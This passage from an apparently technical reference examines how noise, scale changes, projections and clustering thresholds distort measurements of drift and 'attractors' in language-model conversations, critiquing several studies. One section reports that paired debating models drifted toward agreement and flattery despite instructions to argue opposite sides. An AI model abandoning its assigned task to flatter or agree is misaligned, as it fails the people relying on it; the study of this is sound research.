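where the error e(t) has mean zero, is independent from turn to turn, and has total variance σ² when summed over all dimensions. The measured step is the true step plus e(t+1) − e(t). When we square it and take the expected value, the products of independent terms average to zero, but the squares of the two errors remain:

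E|y(t+1) − y(t)|² = |x(t+1) − x(t)|² + 2σ².

If σ² is 0.02 and the conversation doesn't move at all, the expected squared step is 0.04. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every step may be about 0.2 long. Adding up the steps gives a distance of 4 after 20 turns and 8 after 40, all of it from noise. But the distance from the first turn stays at about 0.2, because it contains the error of only two readings.

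Noise also makes real differences in speed look smaller. With the same σ², a true step of 0.1 produces a typical measured step of 0.22, and a true step of 0.2 produces one of 0.28. The second conversation is moving twice as fast as the first but appears only about a quarter faster.

Any measurement of movement from imprecise positions has this problem. *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are* describes it for recorded journeys. *Noise and ergodic properties of Brownian motion in an optical tweezer* (2020) derives the same 2σ² for a particle held by a laser, and points out that the error is noticeable mainly at short time lags. If a conversation moves 0.1 per turn in a straight line, noise makes up 80% of the expected squared distance between consecutive turns but only about 4% between turns ten apart.

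The same error can make a wandering conversation look confined. In a random walk, squared distance grows in proportion to time, so if it should be 0.01 after one turn, it should be 0.10 after ten. If the error adds 0.04 to both, the measured values are 0.05 and 0.14, and a tenfold increase looks like a less than threefold one. *Improved estimation of anomalous diffusion exponents in single particle tracking experiments* (2012) finds that noise always lowers the estimated rate of growth in this way. A researcher could overestimate how far a conversation moves each turn and also wrongly conclude that something is limiting its movement.

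### Sampling the same turn again

Particle researchers measure the noise on a particle that doesn't move and subtract it. A researcher can do much the same with a conversation by stopping at turn t, generating several replies from the same transcript, and using their spread to estimate the noise variance σ². Subtracting 2σ² from the squared step between single replies removes, on average, the inflation caused by noise.

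Another method doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* uses it to measure how fast brain activity changes, and it carries over to conversations as follows:

1. At turns t and t+1, generate extra replies from the transcript as it stood at that turn, and divide them into sets A and B.
2. Average the embeddings in each set at each turn.
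3. Calculate the change from t to t+1 separately for A and for B.
4. Take the dot product of the two changes, instead of squaring one of them.

The errors in A and B are independent, so their product averages to zero, and the product of the two measured changes averages to the squared true step. Suppose the true value of a one-dimensional score is constant, but set A gives 4 and then 6 while set B gives 5 and then 4. The squared steps are 4 and 1, but the product of the changes is 2 × (−1) = −2. Over many repetitions, these products average to zero. Negative estimates are therefore normal when there is little movement, and replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

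The reply that stays in the conversation shouldn't be in either set, because it affects what the model writes next and so its error isn't independent of the next step. For the same reason, the 2σ² formula is only approximate when a researcher uses the conversation's own replies. If a reply is unusually formal and the model continues in that style, the errors in neighbouring replies partly cancel and the inflation is smaller.

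The correction matters most when researchers compare models or settings. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that conditions with different amounts of noise have different amounts of bias. Raising the temperature makes replies to the same transcript more varied, so it usually raises the summed distance even if the persona is just as stable. Varied phrasing can similarly distort a comparison with a terser model. Errors by a judge model also inflate squared changes in its scores.

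### When word choice and meaning disagree

The clearest case of two measures giving opposite results comes from a study of writing over several years. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,086 scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and HuffPost articles by 412 people who had each written for at least five consecutive years. For every human text, a language model wrote one on the same topic and with the same target length. In one condition the model had no access to its earlier texts, and in the other it received a short summary of them for each previous year.

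The researchers converted each text into numbers in three ways. The first used word frequencies, weighted towards words that few texts contain and compressed to 10 dimensions. The second used 384-dimensional sentence embeddings, and the third used 20 features for apparent personality, sentiment and style. They averaged each writer's texts by year and defined drift as the sum of the straight-line distances between successive yearly averages. The table gives the share of the 412 pairs in which the person drifted more than the model when the model had no history.

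| Measure | DeepSeek V1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| Sentence embeddings | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Personality, sentiment and style | 76% | 83% | 97% |

In the same texts, people usually drifted more than models when measured by sentence embeddings, but less when measured by word frequencies. The metric also changed how the three models ranked by drift relative to the human writers. Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted most in word frequencies and least in sentence embeddings, while GPT-4o mini drifted most in sentence embeddings and least in personality, sentiment and style.

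The reversal is robust. Giving the models summaries of their earlier work moved the shares by at most 10 percentage points and changed none of the directions. In a further test with four models and three kinds of prompt, the average share was 78–80% for sentence embeddings and 22–26% for word frequencies. With a different encoder, E5-Large, the embedding share fell to about 68% but stayed above half for all six models tested. Cao and colleagues tested only whether people drifted more, so their p-values of 1.0 for word frequencies are not a test of whether people drifted less. But with 412 pairs, even the 33% for DeepSeek is about seven standard errors below one half.

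They interpret the result as models changing their wording while staying in a narrow region of meaning. That is plausible, but the drift scores also include noise. The scientists contributed only one abstract a year, so the peculiarities of a single text don't average out. If people's texts within a year vary more in meaning than a model's do, noise alone would raise people's embedding drift. The distance from the first year to the last shows the same reversal and avoids adding up the noise of every step, but it still includes the noise in those two yearly averages.

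The models without history carried no state from one year to the next, so their measured drift came from changes in the prompts and from random sampling. Yet in word frequencies, it usually exceeded the drift of people whose interests and style could develop. A high drift score is therefore not evidence that a system has changed internally. The study doesn't cover chat, where each reply becomes part of the next input, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to conversations.

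### Turns, tokens and exchanges

The drift rate also depends on the unit of time. Suppose one model writes 50 tokens per reply and drifts by 0.02 per turn, while another writes 500 tokens per reply and drifts by 0.05. The second drifts two and a half times as fast per turn. But the first drifts by 0.4 per 1,000 tokens it writes and the second by only 0.1, so the first drifts four times as fast per token.

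A "turn" can mean a single message or an exchange of two, which changes the estimated drift rate per turn by a factor of two. ContextEcho gives session length in user turns but some of its early measurements in single messages. Counting tokens avoids this ambiguity, but models divide text into tokens differently, so words or characters are safer for comparing models from different developers.

If drift is constant per token and replies get longer during a conversation, drift per turn increases. The choice of unit also matters in the equation from Bigelow and colleagues. With α = 0.5, a starting level of −4, γ = 1 and no steering, the log-odds after N examples are −4 + √N. They reach −2 after 4 examples, 0 after 16, 2 after 36 and 4 after 64. The log-odds therefore change at a constant rate when measured against √N, but more and more slowly per example.

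Drift is best measured per turn if the latest user message largely determines the model's position, as Lu and colleagues' regression suggests, and per token if the amount of accumulated text matters more. Researchers who don't know which matters more can report both rates, along with the average length of replies at each turn. For an early jump like the one in ContextEcho, the size and timing of the change are more informative than a rate.

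### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Replacing a score with its log-odds is a monotone change, so it preserves the order of any two readings, the turn at which a conversation crosses a given level, and whether the measure rose or fell between two turns. If two conversations start at the same value, the one that ends higher has risen more under any monotone change of scale.

That last comparison can fail when the conversations start at different scores. Suppose one conversation goes from 0.02 to 0.12 and another from 0.50 to 0.62 in the same four turns. The second rises more in score (0.12 against 0.10), but the first rises more in log-odds (about 2 against about 0.5). Claims that one model drifts faster, that drift is accelerating, or that an intervention halves the rate all depend on the scale. Averages do too, as in the example of the four-level judge rubric.

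No formula converts a drift measure based on word frequencies into one based on sentence embeddings, because two texts can have similar word frequencies and different embeddings, or the reverse. Even the order of the readings from lowest to highest may differ. Researchers can check how closely two measures are related by plotting them against each other for every turn of every conversation. If the points lie close to a single rising curve, the order of the readings will be mostly the same in both measures. If they form a cloud, a drift rate in one measure is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

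## How the choice of space moves, splits or creates attractors

A change of measure is more likely to alter the attractors than the order of the readings. Attractors defined by the rule that moves a conversation from one state to the next persist under some changes of measure. But when a researcher identifies attractors as places where readings cluster, even a smooth change of scale can add or remove one.

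### Fixed points survive, in a different place

The earlier rule, which halves a number and adds 1, has its attractor at 2. If an observer records 2^x instead of x, each record is twice the square root of the one before. Starting from x = 4, the numbers are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and the records are 16, 8, 5.66 and 4.76. The records approach 4, which is 2², so the attractor has moved but there is still exactly one.

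This works for any invertible change y = h(x). The new rule converts y back to x, applies the old rule F, and converts the result:

G(y) = h(F(h⁻¹(y))).

If x* is a fixed point of F, then G(h(x*)) = h(F(x*)) = h(x*), so h(x*) is a fixed point of the new rule. The same argument applies to every state in a cycle. If h and its inverse are both continuous, states that were close stay close, and attractors and basins are preserved too. If h is also smooth, the fraction of a small deviation that remains after one step stays the same. In the example, it is one half near 2 under the first rule and one half near 4 under the second.

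Noise weakens this guarantee. Suppose each step of the original rule also adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The expected change in x is still zero at x = 2. On the other scale, the noise doubles or halves y. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so the expected next value of y is 2.5√y. That equals y at 6.25, which corresponds to x ≈ 2.64. Dongre and colleagues define the equilibrium as the level with no expected change. Under that definition, the equilibrium of a noisy KL divergence may not correspond to the equilibrium of its logarithm.

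### Peaks that come from the scale

Researchers who study conversations rarely know the rule F, so they usually identify attractors by looking for peaks, the values or regions where many readings fall, but these peaks do not stay the same when the scale changes.

Take the earlier score s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and suppose the hidden quantity z has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on 0 with variance σ². The score squeezes extreme values of z into narrow bands near 0 and 1. Dividing the density of z by the slope of the score curve, which is s(1 − s), gives the density of the scores. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero shows where the peaks and dips lie:

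z = σ² tanh(z/2).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through 0 with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1 and −1. The right-hand side therefore has a slope of σ²/2 at zero. When σ² is 2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, and the scores have one peak at 0.5. When σ² is above 2, there are two more solutions, one on each side of zero, which give the scores two peaks with a dip between them at 0.5.

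When z has a variance of 4, the scores peak at 0.02 and 0.98. About 27% of the readings are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 16% are between 0.4 and 0.6, although the two ranges have the same total width. The distribution of z still has a single peak. If z is pulled towards 0 at every turn, while random pushes keep its variance at 4, the pull has one fixed point, at a score of 0.5. A researcher who counts peaks in a histogram of the scores would instead report two attractors in the wrong places, and might interpret them as two opposite personas.

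A change of scale can also remove peaks. If the researcher replaces each reading with its percentile rank, the histogram becomes flat whatever its original shape. An empty gap between two groups of readings is more robust, because no continuous, invertible change of scale can close it. In a small sample, though, an empty gap looks much like a thinly populated one.

### What a projection hides and adds

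Every measure of a conversation discards information, so it can change the attractors more than an invertible change of space would. For example, recording values without their minus signs merged the attractors at 2 and −2.

A projection can also create peaks. The vector in the earlier example, which moves 10 degrees round a circle each turn, never slows down or favours any position. If a researcher records only its horizontal position, from −1 to 1, a full circle of 36 turns gives ten values above 0.9 or below −0.9 and two between −0.1 and 0.1. The vector seems to linger at the two extremes because its movement there is mainly vertical, which the record leaves out.

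### A cycle in wording, a fixed point in meaning

When a model paraphrases a text repeatedly, two measures of the same texts can indicate different kinds of attractor. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, showing each model only its latest version each time. They compared versions by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1.

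Each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. In one GPT-4o mini example, rounds 7 and 9 describe the filibuster as a "safeguard" that prevents a majority from "dominating" the minority, while round 8 calls it a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority. Wang and colleagues score this pattern as 1 minus the average distance between versions two rounds apart. The scores were 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A sentence that never changed would also score 1, so the evidence of a cycle comes instead from comparing all the rounds with one another, which shows the odd-numbered versions forming one group and the even-numbered versions another.

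The loop has a cycle of two states, at least approximately, when measured by wording, but a fixed point when measured by meaning, because both states mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues checked meaning separately, using cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, and found that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better. The contrast is even clearer when a model translates a text into another language and back. A language detector would record a perfect alternation, while an ideal measure of meaning would record no movement.

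The cycle is fairly robust. It persisted at higher temperatures and when the researchers switched between four models or four prompts. The score on longer texts was 0.77 without edits. It fell to 0.73 when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round, and to 0.62 when they swapped words, though the edits may account for part of the fall. The main experiment favoured repetition because the researchers sampled ten candidates each round and kept the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

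The length of the cycle depends on the model's input. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the previous version as well as the current one, so that the next had to differ from both, the cycle had three states instead of two. A chat model that received every earlier version might take much longer to repeat itself. Unlike an ordinary conversation, the task also requires the model to express the same meaning in new words at every step.

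### Five attractors, two or one

Tacheny's rewriting loop, in which a model rewrote a sentence 50 times to make it more fluent, shows how much the number of attractors depends on a threshold. The clustering program goes through the sentences in order. It keeps a cluster open while each sentence has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and lies within a chosen radius of the cluster's average, but it tolerates two violations in a row. Tacheny calls the cluster's average an attractor. The same 50 rewrites gave these results.

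| Radius | Clusters | Rounds in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–18, 21–50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–50 |

Tacheny presents this as robustness, since every radius gives lasting clusters and no oscillation. That fairly describes slow movement, but slow movement doesn't require an attractor. Suppose a point moves at constant speed along a line 0.5 units long. A cluster of radius 0.1 can cover 0.2 units of the line, so the program finds three clusters. With a radius of 0.2 it finds two, and with 0.3 it finds one. The program would therefore report one to three attractors, depending on the radius, even though the point never slows down or turns back.

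The paper also describes the spread within clusters as steadily decreasing, which would suggest that the sentence was settling. The spread does decrease across the two clusters at a radius of 0.2, from 0.18 to 0.15, but not steadily across the five at a radius of 0.1, where it is 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080. The last of these five clusters also ends three rounds before the experiment does.

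The division at a radius of 0.2 seems to reflect a real change in what the sentences say. The original sentence is about music connecting people across cultures and generations. Emotion first appears in round 20, and almost every later version mentions it, although the prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning exactly. Grouping all the versions into one cluster hides this change. Still, neither count is the correct one, so a study that reports the number of attractors should also report the radius.

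### When order is enough

Tacheny measures similarity on a scale calibrated to human ratings and argues that the choice of scale doesn't affect the qualitative results, because they depend only on the order of similarities. This is largely right for the clustering program. A test such as "similarity of at least 0.8" gives the same answer on any other increasing scale if the researcher converts the threshold too. Keeping 0.8 while switching from calibrated similarity to raw cosine would change the clusters, particularly if the encoder places its vectors close together.

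The argument has other limits. The calibration method, isotonic regression, usually produces a step function, so different cosines on the same step get the same calibrated value and lose their order. A second encoder can rank pairs of sentences differently from the first, so it is not a rescaled version of it. Averages of similarities also depend on the scale, as averages of judge scores do.

In Tacheny's other loop, the model had to summarise a sentence and then negate its main idea. The program found no clusters at any radius, and Tacheny calls the movement unbounded. A trajectory in this space can wander without settling, but it can't be unbounded, because every embedding has length 1. All the points therefore lie on a sphere, and no two are more than 2 units apart.

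The program can also miss cycles, because it detects oscillation only if the loop stays in each region for several rounds. If a loop alternated perfectly between two sentences with a similarity of 0.3, every step would fail the 0.8 test, no cluster would form, and the program would classify the loop as exploratory. The paper defines an oscillatory regime and reports that neither prompt produced one. The negated sentences stayed unlike the original, so they were not alternating with it, but they could have been alternating among themselves. For each of its two regimes, the paper reports only one run, from one starting sentence and one model with 8 billion parameters.

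Other clustering methods require the number of clusters instead of a radius. K-means divides points into as many groups as the researcher requests, and the groups can look convincing even when the data has no real clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line, two groups account for 75% of the variance and five account for 96%. Embeddings are sensitive to topic, so clusters of endpoints may also reflect only what the conversations were about.

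### Smooth curves from random walks

Plots of conversations usually have two dimensions, which researchers often choose by principal component analysis (PCA). *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk. Its aim was to interpret plots of neural network training, but the mathematics applies to any long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps.

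The walk has no preferred direction, yet the k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of its variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. After t of n steps, the walk's position along the k-th component is proportional to

cos(πkt/n).

The first component therefore traces half a wave and the second a full wave, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc. The researchers simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula almost perfectly.

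Such an arc can easily be mistaken for movement toward an attractor. Along the first component, the walk starts slowly, speeds up, and nearly stops at the end. On a scale from −1 to 1, the formula predicts that a 20-step walk moves 0.31 between steps 9 and 11 but only 0.05 between steps 18 and 20. The walk itself never slows. If the researcher recorded 200 steps instead, the apparent slowdown would move to step 200, because it depends on where the recording stops.

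Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a real attractor, where each step keeps a share c of the distance to a central point before adding noise. In a few dimensions, such a walk keeps returning to the centre. In very many dimensions, it wanders round a sphere, staying about 1/√(1 − c²) step lengths from the centre, or 3.2 step lengths when c = 0.95. The average of a conversation's late embeddings may therefore be a point that no reply comes near. It is reasonable to call that average an attractor if this means only that replies are pulled towards it, but the reply closest to it may be unusual.

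### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. Each debate began with the same neutral message for every pair. One model was instructed to support a position and the other to oppose it, for 20 turns. Eight models debated copies of themselves, although Claude Opus 4.5 did so for only 10 turns. Seven models also debated different models, in 17 pairings that the researchers call mixed-play.

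They subtract the average embedding of all responses on the same topic from each response's embedding, to reduce the effect of subject matter. The last response in a debate is its endpoint. They then plot the self-play conversations along two principal components. In this plot, the models start together and move apart into separate regions.

The result on random walks concerns a single walk, so it doesn't apply directly to this plot, which uses PCA fitted to many conversations together. But independent random walks from a common start would also move apart, so the important question is whether debates by the same model on different topics end near one another.

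### A score that cannot fall below one

Ko and Geiping measure how separate each model's endpoints are with a score called S_basin. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's endpoints around their average. They interpret values above one as evidence of local separation, and all eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08.

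The score can't be below one for any data. This is the present reference's own finding, and it follows from the paper's definitions. Write p_j for the endpoints of the model in question, μ for their average and W for their average squared distance from μ. Write q_i for the endpoints of a rival. For each pair,

|q_i − p_j|² = |q_i − μ|² + |p_j − μ|² − 2(q_i − μ)·(p_j − μ).

Now average over all pairs. The first term becomes D, the average squared distance from the rival's endpoints to μ. The second becomes W. The third vanishes, because the differences p_j − μ add up to zero. The average squared distance between the two sets is therefore D + W. Since W is the same for every rival, the nearest rival is the one with the smallest D, and

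S_basin = (D + W)/W = D/W + 1.

D can't be negative, so S_basin is always at least one. The paper's appendix also reports D/W for the nearest rival, under the name S_cent. In its tables, the two scores differ by 1.00 for every model, in 384 dimensions and in two.

If two models had identical sets of endpoints, D would equal W and the score would be 2, so 2 is a more meaningful benchmark. Four of the eight models fall below it: Nemotron (1.50), Grok 4.1 (1.55), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81) and Claude Opus (1.84). For Grok, D/W is 0.55, so Gemini Flash's endpoints are closer, by average squared distance, to the centre of Grok's region than Grok's own endpoints are.

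A score below 2 does not show that two models overlap either, so the score is a poor test in both directions. Gemini Flash has by far the most compact set of endpoints, and a compact set can lie close to another model's average without overlapping that model's endpoints.

The same tables allow a better comparison than S_basin. D is the rival model's spread plus the squared distance between the two models' average endpoints. For Grok and Gemini Flash, that squared distance is about 0.10. With 20 topics each, we would expect random variation alone to produce about 0.02. The two models' average endpoints therefore seem to differ, even though S_basin can't show it.

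### The same debates in 384 dimensions and in two

Separation and convergence both depend on whether Ko and Geiping calculate them in the full embedding space or in the plane of the plot.

| Result | 384 dimensions | 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose own spread is smaller than the variation between models | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Models whose endpoints vary less across topics than their first turns did | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
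| Final spread across topics ÷ spread at turn 1, Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 5.7 |
| Gemini Flash's influence on its partners, by straight-line distance | −0.09 | +0.06 |

Gemini Flash's debates on different topics converge in the full 384-dimensional space but spread apart in the two-dimensional PCA plane. Both can happen because the plane contains about 1% of the spread across topics at turn 1 and about 12% at the end, so the spread within it can grow while the total shrinks. PCA selects directions along which responses vary a lot, which makes the plane poorly suited to detecting convergence. The researchers acknowledge that the projection probably distorts the spread, and they base their main measurements on all 384 dimensions.

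Six of the eight models have the same spread at turn 1, 0.3132. Six models writing their own replies would be unlikely to have the same spread to four decimal places, so turn 1 is probably the shared opening message. If so, the models start together in the plot because they were given the same text, and the ratios compare their final replies with the researchers' prose.

### Averaging before measuring

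Ko and Geiping test whether different models move closer together in mixed-play. They divide the distance between the models' mixed-play endpoints by the distance between their self-play endpoints, then subtract the result from 1. This contraction averages 23.6% when they calculate it topic by topic, and is 44.0% when they first average each model's endpoints over all topics.

The difference arises because averaging cancels opposite movements. Suppose two models end 10 units apart in self-play on each of two topics. In mixed-play, the first ends 6 units to the left of the second on one topic and 6 units to the right on the other. The distance is 6 on each topic, so the contraction is 40%. But the models' averages over the two topics coincide, so the contraction measured between averages is 100%.

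Whether the researchers average across topics before or after measuring movement also affects which model seems to influence the other. For each model, they measure how far its mixed-play endpoint lies along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's. A value of 0 means the model didn't move, and 1 means it reached its partner's endpoint. The model that moves less counts as dominant. Averaging first changes which model is dominant in 7 of the 17 pairings, so the researchers use the topic-by-topic figures for their main claims.

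On those figures, Claude Haiku moves least, by 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moves most, by 0.67, though nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Haiku is dominant against all five of its partners, but its small margin over Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance. Grok and Qwen are paired twice, listed in opposite orders, and Qwen is dominant by a similar amount both times, which suggests the measure is reasonably repeatable.

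This measure has a bias towards finding influence. A recorded self-play endpoint includes random variation that another run of the same debate would not repeat, and the line to the partner starts from that endpoint. Suppose the partner has no effect, so the mixed-play endpoint is just another sample of the model's own behaviour. The expected movement is then roughly

n_A / (n_A + n_B + g²),

where n_A and n_B are the run-to-run variances of the two models' endpoints and g is the true distance between their averages on that topic. If all three terms are equal, a model that ignores its partner seems to move a third of the way towards it.

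The bias can't explain Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash, however. Haiku's endpoints are much more spread out than Gemini's, so the bias would tend to make Haiku look like the one that moves. But Gemini moved further than Haiku, by 0.48 of the distance between them. This is good evidence that Haiku influenced Gemini, and the conversations are consistent with that. In one debate about phones in schools, Haiku began to comment on whether the two models were really testing their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite soon did the same.

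The researchers also report that endpoints lie off the line between the two self-play endpoints by an average of 0.82 of its length. They compare this with self-play endpoints from other topics, which give 0.75. So most of the distance reflects ordinary variation between topics, and only the remaining 0.07 might come from the interaction.

### One region or eight

The number of regions also changes when the measure is a judge score. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). Although the two sides had opposite instructions, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. Late in the debates, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron all averaged between 0.80 and 0.90 for agreement. A researcher who measured only agreement could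 describe these four models as sharing one friendly attractor.

Other traits separate the models again. Haiku averaged 0.33 for meta-commentary in self-play, and the next-highest model averaged 0.12. Nemotron combined high agreement with the most intense language. GPT-4o mini's debates sometimes turned into exchanges of thanks.

Whether two copies of Grok shared a region also depended on the measure. Their embeddings grew similar, but their answers to a questionnaire about the topic stayed far apart.

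Word overlap and embedding similarity also gave different results. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, word overlap between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, as if the conversations were settling. But embedding similarity stayed flat or fell in several cases, and the conversations kept moving away from the opening topic. In the paraphrasing loop, by contrast, the wording alternated while the meaning stayed the same.

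### Attraction or authorship

Ko and Geiping tested whether the regions are specific to each model by replacing the opposing roles with neutral ones, repeating some self-play debates with three random seeds, and recalculating the results with a second encoder that produces 768 numbers per response. The models still ended in different regions. Contraction was similar for most pairs. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for example, it was 68% with the first encoder and 70% with the second. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the roles, chance or one encoder. However, both encoders learned to recognise similar sentences, so they may share weaknesses.

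They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each endpoint's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the groups hardly differ. Grouping by model gave 0.066. Almost none of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels scored as high (p < 0.001), so the model does make a difference, but the effect is small, equivalent to an endpoint being about 7% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, but this is only weak evidence that topic doesn't matter, because the researchers had already subtracted each topic's average.

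These results make it fairly likely that each model's endpoints have something in common, but they are much weaker evidence that anything attracts conversations to those endpoints. Two newspaper columnists who write about the same 20 topics will also produce two recognisable groups of articles, because each has a style. Similarly, a model that wrote in its own style from its first reply to its last would produce a recognisable group of endpoints, even if the debates were repeated with new seeds or neutral roles.

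The plots show the models moving apart gradually, which a fixed style alone would not produce. But if turn 1 is the shared opening message, part of this movement is the change from someone else's text to the model's own, and replies may also resemble the opening less as a debate goes on. It would be fairer to measure from each model's first reply. If a model's replies on different topics started far apart and ended close together, that would be evidence of convergence, while an equal spread at both ends would suggest a constant style.

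Mixed-play is some evidence against pure authorship, because a model's endpoint moves when its partner changes. This shows that models influence each other's replies, but that influence could be ordinary imitation. To test whether a model would return to its own region, a researcher would have to remove the partner's influence and let the conversation continue.

Claude Opus shows that an embedding can differ greatly from a reader's view of what counts as an attractor. In one of its debates, short symbolic messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here" replaced the argument. They resemble the near-silent endings that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4, and a reader would probably put them all in one category. Yet Opus had the widest spread of endpoints in the study, 2.6 times its spread at turn 1. A judge asked about silence might therefore identify an attractor that doesn't appear in the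 embedding. One debate can't establish the reason, but very short messages give an encoder little to work with, and a single word can change the vector a great deal.

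## Tests that separate an attractor from an artifact

Conversations may end alike because they reached an attractor, or because of a writing style, a random walk or a quirk of the software. Several tests can separate these explanations. The weakest are checks on the set-up, which can discredit an attractor but never establish one. Null models, prediction and agreement between measures are stronger. The strongest test is to disturb a conversation and see whether it returns, because returning is part of the definition of an attractor.

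### Checks on the set-up

In an informal experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 talked to each other for 30 turns. Near the end, one copy claimed to have been a human facilitator all along, which looked like a new attractor. A reader noticed that this reply began with a label for a human speaker, apparently the one that marks the user's turn in Claude's chat format, and that the message before it contained the word "complete". The reader suggested that the model had stopped replying as itself and was continuing the transcript as it might any document.

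The stopping rule also mattered, because the other copy answered the claim with a question and the conversation would have continued if the software hadn't stopped it at 30 turns. The experimenter had seen the claim in only one conversation. The reader also suspected that the run had used a different system prompt (the operator's instructions) from the reported one, because both copies seemed to know from the start that they were two AIs. Nobody tested the label explanation, but a researcher could easily do so by returning to the turn before the claim, generating a few dozen replies with the label blocked, and letting each conversation continue.

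The opening prompts can also affect where a conversation ends up. All five in this experiment were variations on "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", which may encourage mystical or very positive conversations. The experimenter therefore told two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, and they still ended in a repetitive technical loop. In another run, a system prompt forbade the model's habit of designing systems, but a full branching decision procedure had still appeared by turn 22. This is modest evidence that GPT-5.2's habit doesn't depend on one prompt.

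Self-play software also usually prompts the models for another reply even after the conversation has finished, so a long exchange of goodbyes may only show that the models had no way to stop. Anthropic found that when Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, it usually did so before the spiritual phase. This is a reason to run every self-play experiment both with and without an exit.

If conversations end the same way despite changes to the system prompt, the turn labels and the stopping rule, the software is probably not the cause. The ending may still just be the model's usual style.

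### Null models

A null model generates the data a researcher would expect without an attractor. James Theiler and colleagues made this a standard procedure in 1992, under the name of surrogate data, to distinguish chaos from noise in physical measurements. For a conversation, the steps are:

1. Choose an explanation that doesn't involve an attractor, such as a constant writing style.
2. Generate artificial conversations, called surrogates, in which only that explanation operates.
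3. Compute the same statistic for the real conversation and for every surrogate.
4. Reject the explanation if the real value is more extreme than nearly all the surrogate values.

If the real conversation came from the same process as the 19 surrogates, each of the 20 would be equally likely to have the highest value, so the real one would rank highest by chance one time in 20.

The surrogates have to fit the claim being tested. Theiler's best-known kind preserves how closely each value in a series resembles earlier values and scrambles everything else. A score that moves halfway to a fixed level at every turn, apart from some noise, has an attractor. But the resemblance between successive values fully describes that pull, so the surrogates would have it too. The test would then find nothing unusual, which is why other surrogates suit conversations better.

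| Surrogate | What it removes | What can still beat it without an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| The same replies in shuffled order | The order of events | Any slow change, including a random walk |
| A random walk with the same step size | Any pull towards a region | A constant style or a constant topic |
| Single-turn answers to the same messages | The conversation's history | Imitation of earlier replies |
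| Replies after an unrelated history of the same length | The content of the history | A topic that carries over from turn to turn |

Shuffling is the easiest of these tests to run and the easiest to pass. In a sequence of 20 replies from the earlier random walk, neighbouring replies have an average similarity of 0.95. Shuffling the sequence lowers that average to about 0.72. The walk therefore passes the test easily, although it has no attractor.

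Single-turn answers show whether endpoints reflect dynamics or only a writing style. Ko and Geiping repeated their debates with neutral roles, new seeds and a second encoder, but every conversation kept its history. A researcher could have each model answer one question on each topic in a fresh chat. Suppose a model's fresh answers on different topics have an average similarity of 0.40. If its replies at turn 20 also average 0.40, the region where the debates end reflects only the model's style. If they average 0.60, something in the debates made the replies more alike.

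*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) used nulls of this kind on loops in which GPT-4o mini continued a text, paraphrased it, summarised and negated it, or played both sides of a dialogue. One null shuffled the steps of each run, and two others generated every step from the opening alone. To count as evidence, a statistic had to exceed the null average by at least two standard deviations and by at least half the pooled standard deviation of the real and null values.

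This was one of four criteria, and Kaplanski called a loop "attractor-like" if it met at least three. The others were that the final cluster of embeddings could be predicted, that the result held with most of the encoders, and that the runs contracted, collapsed or came back to where they had been. The three loops without dialogue met three criteria even under a stricter reading. The evidence is weakest for the two dialogues, which are the loops most like a chat. The main one, between a curious user and a helpful agent, qualified only under the more lenient reading, and a small second one didn't qualify at all.

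Kaplanski also couldn't run the no-history nulls on dialogues, because each message is a reply to another. A partial substitute is to give the model only its partner's latest message. If the replies match those from the full conversation, the older history isn't needed to explain them. If they differ, the older history affects the replies, but it may not be drawing the conversation toward an attractor.

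### Agreement between measures

If an encoder and a judge model both show a change, a peculiarity of either one alone is a less likely explanation.

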